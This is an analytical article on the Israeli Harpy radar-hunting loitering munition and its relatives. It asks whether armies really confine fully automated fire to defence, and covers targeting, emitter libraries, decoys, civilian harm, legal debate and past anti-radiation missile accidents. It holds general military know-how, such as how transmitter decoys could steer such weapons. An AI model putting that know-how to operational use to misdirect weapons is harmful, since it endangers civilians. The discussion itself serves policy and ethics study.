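# The Harpy and other autonomous radar-hunting munitions: is full automation of weapons really limited to defence?

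## What is the Harpy, and what claim does it challenge?

The Harpy is an expendable Israeli drone that searches for radars and destroys them by diving into them. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms maker, first tested it in 1989 and still sells it. A crew typically launches the drone from a canister, on land or on a ship, towards an area where enemy air defences may be, without knowing where any particular radar is. The drone flies a search pattern, for hours if necessary, until its receiver picks up a transmission that matches one of its programmed radar types. Then it dives on the source and explodes. No one chose that specific radar, and the crew does not know at the moment of impact which one the drone has hit.

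IAI, the Harpy's maker, advertises it as "Fully Autonomous" and tells customers that they can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) promotes it as sensor and shooter in a single platform. Vendors have reasons to overstate what a weapon can do, but Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, described the Harpy in much the same way, working partly from IAI's own web page. They could find no other loitering weapon in service that picked its own targets.

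Several air forces operate the Harpy, a weapon designed to find its own targets and attack them. It challenges the common claim that armed forces let machines fire on their own only in defence. Warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles without human approval, because approval would come too late. In an attack, according to this claim, a person still picks the target.

### Radars, and the weapons that home on them

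A radar sends out radio pulses and locates objects by their echoes. It is one kind of emitter, a device that transmits radio energy. Many emitters are civilian, including radars at airports and on merchant ships. An air-defence battery needs its radar to find aircraft and guide missiles towards them, but every transmission reveals the radar's position. Anti-radiation weapons home in on these transmissions.

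Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* traces the need for such weapons to the surface-to-air missile. The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to these missiles in Vietnam alone. American "Wild Weasel" crews flew at missile batteries to draw them out so that other aircraft could strike them. Air forces call this work suppression of enemy air defences, which means attacking or silencing the radars and missiles that threaten their aircraft. Silencing can be enough, since a battery that switches off its radar to survive has trouble aiming. The Harpy both searches for radars and strikes them, with no pilot at risk.

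The Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area until it finds a target or an operator gives it one, and then crashes into it. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that goes after the same kind of target. HARM flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour over at most 90 kilometres, so it spends about four and a half minutes in the air. A pilot who fires one without a known radar to target will almost certainly waste it. The Harpy has a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour and a range of 500 kilometres, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. Some published figures put the range at 200 kilometres, which would still mean more than an hour. A crew can therefore launch the Harpy before locating a radar and let the drone search for one.

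The sensor and software in a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those in an ordinary homing missile. But the munition searches for longer and over a larger area, and the person launching it needs to know less about the target.

The other relevant kind of weapon is point defence, which fires automatically at short range on missiles, shells or aircraft about to hit a ship, a vehicle or a base. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* notes that the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has protected ships automatically for decades. The Dutch Goalkeeper is similar, and Russia's Arena protects armoured vehicles against rockets.

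The operators of HARM, Phalanx and Harpy have quite different jobs. The pilot who fires a HARM has selected the radar it will hit, so specialists call the pilot "in the loop". A Phalanx crew selects no targets once the gun is in automatic mode, but it is "on the loop" because it watches and can stop the firing. A Harpy crew only launches the weapon and is "out of the loop" from then on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the same three labels to explain American policy.

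Supervision is weaker than it sounds, though. An incoming missile may leave so little time that the supervisor cannot prevent a wrong shot and can only shut the system down before the next one. Still, the crew of a ship's gun sits beside it and can cut its power, while a Harpy crew has no comparable control. IAI has since built a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, whose operator can call off an attack at any stage, according to Janes, so the Harpy's lack of a veto is a design choice rather than an inherent limit of radar-homing drones.

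### One claim in three versions

A testable version of the claim, here called the defensive condition, is that armed forces accept full automation of firing only for defence against incoming attack. "Full automation" means that no person chooses or approves the individual target, whether or not someone is watching. "Incoming attack" means that a weapon, or an aircraft about to use one, is already on its way.

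The Harpy protects friendly pilots, but that does not make it defensive. The radar it attacks is not an incoming weapon, and the pilots it protects are usually on their way to bomb a target. IAI itself recommends the drone to forces "planning strikes" and promises them a safe corridor inside enemy airspace. The crew also chooses when to launch. A radar may transmit only briefly, so there is some urgency in hitting it, but the urgency comes from pursuing a target, not from being under attack. If protecting one's own side were enough to make a weapon defensive, nearly every attack on an enemy weapon would qualify, and the condition that a weapon be defensive would exclude almost nothing.

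People assert the defensive condition in at least three senses, and the Harpy does different damage to each.

As a description, the claim concerns what armed forces have fielded. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing supervised automatic defences, all of them for situations in which a human could not react in time. They named two exceptions, the Harpy and the PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, calls defensive systems the most common autonomous weapons, and counts mines among them. Campaigners for a treaty write in Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* that sensor-triggered weapons have "for the large part" been defensive, and they put the word "defensive" in quotation marks.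 The Harpy alone disproves the claim that fully automated weapons are only defensive, but a single example can't show whether most of them are.

Lawmakers and advocates have also tried to make the condition a rule. On 17 July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9729, a bill that would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous weapons. The bill exempts missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages lethally, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. Current US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in Weapon Systems")*,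 is looser. It bans no autonomous weapons, but requires extra approval from senior officials for those outside its list of exempt uses. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

The Harpy refutes the idea that a rule limiting full automation to defence already binds every armed force, though it no more refutes the rule itself than a speeding driver refutes a speed limit. It is also a good test of a draft bill, H.R. 9729. The bill's exemption would not seem to cover the Harpy, since a radar on the ground is not an incoming weapon. It is less clear whether the bill's main requirement would apply, because a strike on a radar with its crew close by may or may not count as "intentionally lethal". In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), Eric Wesley, a retired American general,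 and Aaron Poynton, a defence-technology executive, raise a larger difficulty. They argue that once Congress accepts that some threats move too fast for human approval, the question becomes which missions allow machines to fire without it. That seems right as far as it goes, although a legislature can permit one exception and refuse the next.

The boldest version of the claim is a prediction that armed forces will keep humans in command of attack, whatever the technology allows. Officials have encouraged this view. In March 2016 Bob Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, said that the United States would not grant automated systems the right to kill (Breaking Defense, *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons*, 2016). Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets in May 2026 that humans must make life-and-death decisions, which is closer to a moral demand than to a forecast.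 Other American officials have hedged, warning that the United States might have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Harpy weakens the prediction because it shows that at least one country built a fully automatic attack weapon, and that others bought it, long before anyone could blame an AI arms race. But one old weapon with a narrow set of targets does not refute a forecast about armed forces in general. Recent American conduct may be more serious evidence against the forecast. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected that restriction. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that safeguards will not hold. That conclusion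 is premature, because a customer can refuse a supplier's veto without planning to do what it forbids, but the rejection is still worrying. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will cover unmanned systems of every kind, many of them with human operators, so its creation does not settle who will choose targets, though it does mean that the question will come up more often.

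For AI, the claim matters most as a prediction, because people cite the confinement of automatic fire to defence as a reason to expect restraint once AI can speed up command. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes the danger that software will keep shrinking the time for human decisions. If that happens, attack could become as hurried as missile defence is now, and the restraint would last only if militaries had a reason for it besides having enough time.

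### What might lie behind the word "defensive"

Even if most weapons that fire without a human choice are defensive, that pattern needs an explanation, and there are three possible ones to test.

The word may describe a real limit, meaning that armed forces and the ministries above them refuse to automate attack because it is attack, and would refuse even a cheap, reliable weapon that commanders wanted. The best evidence would be records showing that they rejected such a weapon for that reason. A cancelled programme proves little unless we know why it was cancelled. The US Navy had a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s and dropped it in the 1990s, which supports a real limit if the navy objected to automated attack, but not if the missile was just unreliable or no longer useful. Evidence against a real limit would include armed forces buying Harpies without anyone objecting to automated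 attack, or approval procedures in which officials never ask whether a weapon attacks or defends.

"Defensive" may instead be shorthand for other conditions that armed forces care about and that point defences happen to meet. Scharre and Horowitz note that the systems in their survey protect fixed sites or crewed vehicles, fire at objects and not at people, and have a supervisor close enough to disable them by hand. Stop Killer Robots adds a fixed target profile, which is a description of what the weapon may hit.

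Anti-personnel landmines and the Harpy both show that the shorthand of limiting full automation to defence does not always match the conditions behind it. Landmines often guard a position, which is a clearly defensive use, yet a treaty bans them, partly because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The Harpy is used to attack, but it targets only equipment of a programmed type. Wesley and Poynton make roughly this distinction. They want the strictest human review for weapons that select people or operate in populated areas, and would allow more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment in a bounded battlespace.

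The Harpy, however, fails to meet many of the conditions on Scharre and Horowitz's list. No one supervises it, no one can reach it to switch it off, and it roams over a wide area. If armed forces accept it anyway, then either the type of target must matter most or the list is wrong. An explanation with this many conditions can also fit almost any history if its defenders pick the relevant ones afterwards, so they should have to name them beforehand. It would count strongly against the explanation if armed forces accepted a defensive weapon but rejected an attacking one that matched it in target, supervision, area and running time.

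The last possibility is that "defensive" is a convenient label that officials and manufacturers attach to weapons they have already decided to keep. Signs of this would be a definition that is broadened whenever someone needs it to be, or a weapon that is described as protection in a speech to diplomats and as a strike weapon in a sales brochure. Suppression of enemy air defences is easy to label this way, because the attacker can say it is protecting its pilots even though the radar it destroys is part of somebody's defences. The label would be more credible if officials had applied it consistently against their own interests, for instance by giving up a weapon they wanted because they could not honestly call it defensive.

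## How does a Harpy find and attack a radar without an operator?

Which of these explanations fits the Harpy depends partly on how much its crew has already decided and how much is left to the drone. In an October 2025 brochure, IAI calls the Harpy "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system". But IAI's sales copy can be imprecise. The same brochure advertises more than 40 years of field experience, which is hard to reconcile with a first test in 1989.

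The fullest public account of a mission is *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which the aviation news site The Aviationist prepared with IAI's help, omitting sensitive information. Two academics, Watts and Bode (2023), gathered brochures, press reports and official statements on 24 loitering munitions in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. They warn that they have not used these weapons or seen them tested, and that public claims about autonomy can be vague or contradictory.

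### What the crew sets before launch

The crew plans each mission and programs the drone in the battery's ground control centre, according to *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, an article on the defence news site Defense Update. The crew can plan a Harpy flight as a standalone mission or fit it around the flights of other aircraft, crewed or unmanned.

One setting is the area in which the drone may attack. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a predetermined zone that the drone reaches by GPS coordinates or a stored route. Another setting is the range of radio frequencies to search. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that a person picks this range in advance. Within it, the drone compares the signals it receives with its emitter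 library, a stored set of descriptions of radar signals. Someone must have recorded or worked out those signals earlier. So IAI's promise that customers can launch without prior intelligence applies only to the target's location, and customers still need to know what the enemy's radars transmit.

IAI unveiled a newer version, the Harpy NG (for "New Generation"), in 2016. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, an Israeli news report on the unveiling, says an operator can load several attack scenarios beforehand, which cover what the drone should do if its main target is missing. The crew also chooses how many drones to send and when. A full battery has a command vehicle and three launchers that hold 12 drones each, for a total of 36.

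### From launch to impact

A rocket launches the drone from its canister, the wings unfold and a small piston engine takes over. The drone then flies to its loitering area without anyone steering it. An earlier IAI product page, quoted by Watts and Bode, describes this step. Ynetnews gives the Harpy NG's average speed as 120 kilometres an hour, so it would take an hour and forty minutes to reach an area 200 kilometres away. The crew's information about the area would be at least that old when the search begins.

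According to SIPRI, the drone switches on its seeker when it arrives and circles while searching for radar signals. If so, it does not detect radars it passes on the way. Defense Update reports that several Harpys can search the same area without getting in each other's way or overlapping, but this may mean only that the crew assigns each drone its own part of the area. SIPRI reports that the British Brimstone, a missile that finds armoured vehicles in an assigned area, can coordinate with others in the same salvo so that they don't all hit one target. IAI does not claim this ability for the Harpy in its brochure.

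When the seeker picks up a transmission, the drone compares it with the library and begins its dive if it finds a match. This step replaces an operator's choice. IAI writes in its brochure that the Harpy "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" radars, but does not explain how it identifies them. The Aviationist, a secondary source with access to the maker, describes the comparison with a database of known air-defence systems. It reports that the drone attacks once it has "confirmed" the target, which here means that the received signal matches a stored one, without any person looking at the radar.

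Much less is public about what a Harpy does when several radars match. SIPRI writes that the drone may use pre-programmed rules to rank targets and will move on to secondary targets if it can't find the primary ones. But SIPRI's source for this is the Ynetnews report, so it doesn't independently confirm that report. The report also covers only a missing target, not two matching radars transmitting at once. IAI has not explained how a Harpy would choose between two such radars, and it isn't clear that the original model could rank targets at all.

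The drone can dive almost vertically, a feature that IAI advertises. The Aviationist explains that most air-defence systems cannot detect or engage anything directly above them.

If the radar stops transmitting during the attack, the drone breaks off and returns to its loitering pattern. IAI's earlier product page listed this feature as "Abort attack in case of target shut down", as Watts and Bode record, but the 2025 brochure leaves it out. The attacker has still silenced the battery for the moment, and the Harpy may be overhead when the radar transmits again. The abort function responds only to the loss of the signal, not to danger to civilians, so the drone would still attack a radar that keeps transmitting beside a crowded road.

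A Harpy that finds no target does not return. The Aviationist reports that IAI left out landing gear and parachutes to save weight and cost, and fitted simple wheels only to recover prototypes during testing. According to Ynetnews, the Harpy NG crashes in an area the operator chose beforehand. For the original Harpy, there is only SIPRI's general observation that most loitering weapons of this kind destroy themselves if they find no target.

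### What the crew decides, and what it cannot know

In a Harpy attack, people choose the area, the kinds of radar, the fallback targets, the number of drones and when to launch. They leave the drone to select which radar of those kinds to attack, when, and in what surroundings.

At launch, the crew may not know whether a matching radar is in the area or whether its operators will switch it on. The crew also does not know what will be next to the radar or when the drone will strike, which could be shortly after it arrives or hours later.

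Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that people can control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and by correcting it when it does something else. The Harpy crew depends almost entirely on prediction. Scharre notes that it may be impossible to recall Harpys already in the air, so after a mistake the crew can only stop launching more. IAI once developed a data link for the Harpy so that someone could designate targets remotely, according to Watts and Bode, but the company still sells the drone as "Fire and Forget".

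The pilot who launches a conventional anti-radiation missile can consider whether a particular radar is worth hitting and whether it is in a city. A Harpy crew can only weigh the value of hitting radars somewhere in an area over the next several hours against the likely harm to civilians. That judgment may be easy over desert in open war, but it is much harder near an airport.

Scharre also points out that commanders cannot send a Harpy on patrol, because it never returns. Launching one amounts to a decision to use lethal force, even though the crew does not know which radar it will destroy. A reusable drone with the same autonomy would be more dangerous in a crisis, because a government could send it to watch a tense border before any fighting, and it might start a war by itself.

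### Compared with a conventional anti-radiation missile

Like the Harpy, the American HARM missile finds a radar by detecting the radar's signal, without emitting one of its own. It does this through a fixed antenna in its nose, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *AGM-88 HARM* (2022).

By Scharre's figures for flight time, the Harpy has at least 33 times as long as a HARM to find a target. The Harpy NG would have 120 times as long, based on the nine hours that Ynetnews reports. The gap in distance is smaller because the drone is slow. A Harpy NG flying at 120 kilometres an hour for nine hours covers 1,080 kilometres, 12 times the HARM's maximum of 90.

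Neither distance is enough to work out how much ground the weapon searches, because that also depends on how far away its seeker can detect a radar. IAI does not publish that range, so any figure in square kilometres would be a guess. The drone can pass over the same ground repeatedly and detect a radar that was off the first time, which a HARM does not have time to do.

The HARM pilot is usually considered to have selected a target, unlike the Harpy crew, but the distinction is a little blurred. Scharre writes that a HARM needs a "known or likely" target, and a pilot who fires at a suspected site, hoping that its radar will come on, is doing what the Harpy crew does on a smaller scale. The HARM's short flight then limits how far the result can differ from what the pilot intended.

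Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software but differ in who chooses the target. Two are the HARM and the Harpy, and the others are imaginary reusable drones that search a wide area as the Harpy does. One of these drones sends its controllers data on each radar it finds, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and fires only after they approve, while the other fires without approval. Scharre judges that requesting approval would need relatively little communications capacity. People could therefore keep the final choice even during a long search, provided that some link to the drone survives.

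### The rest of the family

IAI has built both kinds. The Harpy NG works the same way as the Harpy but has different hardware. In its 2016 announcement, IAI said it had extended the seeker's coverage to much lower frequencies and put it in the larger airframe of the Harop, another of its drones. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* explains that the new seeker was a response to newer air-defence radars, many of which had moved to lower frequency bands.

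The Harop carries daylight and infrared cameras and has an operator. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists air defences, command posts, supply depots, tanks and unmanned boats among the drone's targets. An operator can monitor several Harops at once, take control of one, pick a target on its video feed and order the attack. An older article, FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, also describes an operator who selects targets while the drone loiters.

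The Mini Harpy combines the two seekers in a drone of about 50 kilograms. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises strikes on "emitting and non-emitting targets", which would include a vehicle that transmits nothing. On its product page, IAI offers it with a "man in the loop" or with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". Its published figures have changed since the launch, which Lappin reported for Janes in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

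| Weapon | Seeker | Endurance | Range | Warhead | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar-homing | Scharre: over 2.5 hours; Watts and Bode: 9 hours | Watts and Bode: 200 km; Scharre and Horowitz: 500 km | Defense Update: 15 kg | Programs and launches it |
| Harpy NG | Radar-homing, wider frequency range | Ynetnews: about 9 hours; Defense Update: about 6 hours | IAI: "extended", no figure | Ynetnews: 15 kg | Programs and launches it; SIPRI adds an operator-controlled mode |
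| Harop | Daylight and infrared cameras | IAI: 9 hours; FlightGlobal: 6 hours | The Aviationist: about 200 km | The Aviationist: 15 kg; FlightGlobal: 23 kg | Picks the target on video, can abort; SIPRI adds an autonomous mode |
| Mini Harpy | Radar-homing and cameras | IAI: 1 hour in the brochure; IAI: at least 80 minutes on the product page; Lappin: 2 hours | IAI: 100 km | IAI: 7 kg; Lappin: about 8 kg | Operator-controlled or fully autonomous |

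The nine-hour endurance that Watts and Bode took from IAI's Harpy page probably describes the newer Harpy NG under the old name. Ynetnews reported that the NG stays up 40 percent longer than its predecessor, which would put the older Harpy at a little over six hours. The 200-kilometre range cannot be the total distance flown, since a drone would cover that in under two hours. For the Harop, it is the reach of the link to the operator, according to The Aviationist. The Harpy needs no such link, so its range may be the distance from launcher to search area, but IAI doesn't define it.

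The more important disagreement is about whether these weapons need an operator. SIPRI lists both the Harop and the Harpy NG as able to work with or without one, and adds that full autonomy seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. IAI calls the Harpy autonomous and the Harop "man-in-the-loop". Watts and Bode found analysts who describe the Harop as homing on radars by itself, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that carries only cameras. Because IAI makes the weapons, its account is the better guide to the standard product, though a customer could have ordered something different.

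According to The Aviationist, the Mini Harpy selects targets by itself only when it uses its radar-homing seeker, and an operator chooses them when it uses its cameras. But IAI promises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types" in its brochure. Taken literally, that includes a parked truck with no transmitter, which the drone would have to recognise by its appearance. The claim may be marketing exaggeration, but if it is accurate, the Mini Harpy's autonomy goes well beyond the Harpy's.

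It is also unclear whether the operator can stop a Mini Harpy attack in autonomous mode. The Aviationist reports that the operator can do so in either mode, while Watts and Bode associate this ability with the operator-controlled mode. If The Aviationist is right, a human supervisor can intervene even when the Mini Harpy is autonomous, much as the crew of a ship's automatic gun can, and the weapon is under considerably more human control than the Harpy.

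### Matching a signal and recognising a picture

An air-defence radar repeatedly transmits a signal that its engineers designed, so analysts can measure the signal and store a description of it. The drone then only has to check whether an incoming transmission fits one of the stored descriptions. A truck has no such signature. Its appearance changes with the viewing angle, the light and whether it is covered in netting, and no engineer could write rules for every view. The usual solution is a learned image classifier, a program that learns to distinguish trucks from other things by processing many example pictures.

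Scharre explains why the distinction matters for control. Engineers write the rules of a conventional system and can, at least in principle, read them. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image classifiers, learns its rules in training, and they may be opaque even to its designers. He cites an experiment in which researchers showed such networks images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. All classifiers make some mistakes, and these networks generally performed well. But Scharre was worried because no human would have made these particular mistakes, so an operator could hardly have foreseen them.

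A signal matcher also makes mistakes, but they are easier to anticipate than a neural network's. It tends to confuse transmitters with similar signals, and an analyst with access to the library can look for such pairs before launch. The analyst can also remove a radar type from the library and expect the drone not to attack it, whereas removing a category from what a neural network has learned is much harder.

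The main distinction is between stored target descriptions and learned ones, and a weapon that uses images can rely on either. Norway's Naval Strike Missile, which attacks ships, has an infrared camera. According to SIPRI, the missile's operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional models and store them in a target library. The missile looks for features that identify a ship's class. This is closer to the Harpy's method than to a program that has learned what warships look like.

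None of this contradicts IAI's phrase "fully autonomous", which means only that no operator supervises the weapon. As Scharre points out, a weapon can be fully autonomous in this sense and still do something quite simple, just as a household thermostat runs unsupervised while its owner is out.

CEPA argues that the Harpy is still predictable because people define its rules and it cannot learn or change them, though some risk of collateral damage remains. This is only partly reassuring. The Harpy predictably attacks a matching signal in a set area, but the result also depends on who transmits there over the following hours, which the crew does not control. With identical settings, one Harpy could hit a missile battery and an identical one could hit an unintended radar a day later, without either malfunctioning.

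How well the matching works is largely secret. IAI advertises a "state-of-the-art" seeker with wide frequency coverage, but doesn't publish which radars are in the library, how closely a signal must match before the drone attacks, or whether the drone can store a list of civilian radars to avoid. The company also doesn't rule out that newer seekers use some machine learning, although the public accounts all describe a fixed database. The rules under which armed forces operate these drones are rarely public, so Watts and Bode caution that a weapon may have autonomous functions that its users never switch on. Outsiders can therefore describe the kind of decision a Harpy makes, but can't calculate how often it will pick the wrong radar.

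## Can it attack the wrong radar?

A Harpy can attack the wrong target in four ways. It may mistake a civilian or friendly emitter for an enemy radar, or dive on a decoy transmitter that imitates a radar. It may also hit a genuine enemy radar that stands beside civilians, or one that the commander no longer wants destroyed. All four errors can happen without a malfunction, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

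### Mistaken identity, decoys and outdated orders

A radar-hunting weapon could mistake a civilian radar for a military one partly because the two can share frequencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond* gives the example of Sentinel-1, a European civilian satellite that maps the ground with a radar at 5.405 gigahertz. That is within the band from 5.25 to 5.85 gigahertz, which militaries use for radars on land, ships and aircraft, including the radar of Patriot, an American air-defence system. Coloured crosses that an Israeli analyst noticed on the satellite's images turned out to be interference from military radars. Two signals on the same frequency can still differ in the length and timing of their pulses, but a weapon that identified radars by frequency alone could not tell them apart.

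The risk also depends on how the drone uses its emitter library. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) describes a Harpy that looks up whether a signal is friendly and attacks if it is not, which makes every unlisted radar a target. The Aviationist describes the opposite rule, under which the drone attacks only listed radars. A civilian radar would then be in danger only if its signal resembled a listed one. This rule is more plausible, because a drone that attacked every unlisted radar would often hit a merchant ship before it reached an enemy radar.

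Opposing armies may also use the same type of radar. Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed air defences, and a library that lists such a radar as a target doesn't distinguish the enemy's from those on the drone's own side. A radar's type also doesn't determine whether it is a military target. In 2003 coalition aircraft deliberately struck an air traffic control radar near Basra, in southern Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft respond to Iraqi threats* lists it alongside a mobile early-warning radar and an air-defence command centre. Whether such a strike is justified depends on how the other side uses the radar, and a stored signal doesn't include that information.

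A drone that attacks a decoy has recognised the signal correctly, but there is no radar behind it. If the decoy stands in an empty field, the attacker loses only a drone. The harm could be much worse if the enemy put the transmitter somewhere the attacker would never knowingly bomb. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, dismisses the fear that autonomous weapons will "go rogue" and names tampering as the one real risk, because an enemy or a hacker might take control of a weapon and turn it on civilians. The enemy would not have to hack a Harpy, because a convincing transmitter could be enough to steer it.

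Defense Update reports that conventional countermeasures are useless against the Harpy because its approach is less predictable than a HARM's. That may be true of countermeasures that depend on knowing where the weapon will come from, but it doesn't show that the drone can tell a good copy of a signal from the original. One advantage of the Mini Harpy is its camera, which might help.

A drone may find the right radar after the order to attack it has become outdated. Since launch, the two sides may have agreed a ceasefire, friendly troops may have captured the site, or commanders may have decided that they learn more from listening to the radar than from destroying it. A Harpy NG launched at noon could still be in the air and live at nine in the evening, with no known way to recall it. A cautious commander can reduce this risk only by launching later or sending fewer drones at a time.

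### The radar on the school roof

Sharkey objects that the Harpy cannot tell what surrounds a radar, which might belong to an anti-aircraft station or be on the roof of a school. He repeated the point to a House of Lords inquiry in June 2023, using a hospital roof as his example, according to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

His example covers two separate errors. If the radar on the roof is a civilian one, the drone has misidentified it, and a better library might prevent the attack. If an army has put a military radar there, the drone has identified it correctly but still hits a school, and better signal matching wouldn't prevent that. The Harpy's warhead weighs about 15 kilograms, while the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* puts the HARM's at 145 pounds (66 kilograms). The smaller warhead may spare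 people across the street, though probably not those directly under the radar.

At the same hearing, Sharkey discussed MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells. He did not object to firing at the shells automatically. But he said that, according to the maker's small print, the system can also locate the mortar that fired them. He thought that firing back automatically, without checking whether the mortar was in a village, would be indiscriminate. He called loitering munitions that hunt radars a "cusp weapon", because they are built on the assumption that a radar belongs to an air-defence site.

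Automatic defence is easier to accept partly because a shell in flight has no civilians around it, while a mortar or radar on the ground may. But the risk to civilians depends on where a weapon is used, not on whether it is defensive. A Harpy attack in an empty desert would raise little concern about civilians, while a ship's defensive gun firing low across a crowded harbour would raise a lot.

The usual reply is that planners choose the area. Schmitt makes this argument about autonomous weapons in general, saying that they will attack only targets that meet criteria fixed in advance, within an area that human operators have set. But he also wrote, more than two decades after the first Harpy test, that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, so he did not test his argument against the Harpy, the most obvious case.

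In Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, argues that the commander knows a Harpy will attack only radars that fit the programmed settings, within a certain area and for a limited time. The commander can therefore weigh the likely harm to civilians before launch. For example, the drone's inability to recognise a school doesn't matter if there is no school in the area.

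Felix Boor and Karsten Nowrot, two legal scholars in Hamburg, answered Crootof in Völkerrechtsblog's *Identifying even more common ground* (2015). They argue that planners would need good intelligence about the area, and doubt that there would be much lawful use even then. They mention civilian radars and mobile military radars near hospitals or schools. The mobile radars are the bigger problem for Crootof's argument, because a planner can find every hospital on a map, but a radar truck may park beside one after the drone has taken off. Boor and Nowrot are less convincing when they assume that Harpy crews keep human oversight in practice. Crootof had written only that a South Korean sentry gun was overseen this way, and IAI sells the Harpy as a weapon that needs no oversight.

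Crootof concedes a good deal when she writes that, as a general rule, commanders should not authorise these weapons for long-range unsupervised missions or in unknown territory. A Harpy mission is unsupervised and often long, so her rule would allow only short flights over familiar ground. The less a crew knows about where the radars are, the larger the area it has to search and the harder it is to learn what else is there.

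Richard Moyes, who coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign, made much the same point to the Lords committee. He said that users become less able to predict what a weapon will do as it covers a larger area, runs for longer and uses more complex target descriptions. He would ban any weapon whose area and duration the user cannot limit. He placed the Harop and similar munitions on the boundary of what is acceptable. By IAI's account, however, a Harop has an operator, so his worry fits the Harpy better. Moyes and Crootof disagree less than their camps suggest, since both would judge a mission by the size of the area it covers and how long it lasts.

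### What happened with anti-radiation missiles

Two well-documented accidents with HARM missiles are the nearest evidence of how radar-homing weapons go wrong in war.

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO jet near the Bulgarian border, and the pilot fired a HARM in self-defence. The radar then stopped transmitting, and the missile flew on into a suburb of Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, where it wrecked a house. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reported that NATO's spokesman acknowledged this the next day. The house was empty, according to the Los Angeles Times. In June a British minister told Parliament that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria during the conflict, that NATO had admitted to five, and that no one had been hurt (Hansard, 1999). The minister did not give the types of missile, so it is unclear how many of the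 five were homing on radars.

Analysts familiar with the HARM told the Los Angeles Times that Yugoslav forces might have provoked the shot and then deliberately switched off the radar. That would have made a real radar a kind of decoy. The analysts were speculating while NATO was still investigating.

A Harpy should be less prone to this accident, because it breaks off its dive if the signal disappears. But it then stays armed and keeps searching, and the next matching signal may come from something other than the intended radar. Schmitt compares failures of autonomous weapons to a missile that loses its guidance. The comparison fits the Sofia accident well, but not a Harpy that attacks a civilian radar inside its assigned area while its guidance is working properly.

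The other accident happened on 24 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, when an American F-16 fired a HARM at a radar about 30 miles south of Najaf and hit an American Patriot battery. US Central Command said the radar had locked on to the jet, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the attacker had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. No one was hurt, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. An official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

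The pilot had reason to be afraid. A day earlier, a Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two, and another killed an American navy pilot the following week. In one of these shootings, according to the Defense Science Board, the Patriot system had classified a friendly aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said the F-16 pilot "did the right thing" in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a comment by another F-16 pilot, who said that Patriots had regularly been locking on to American jets and now had one fewer radar to do it with.

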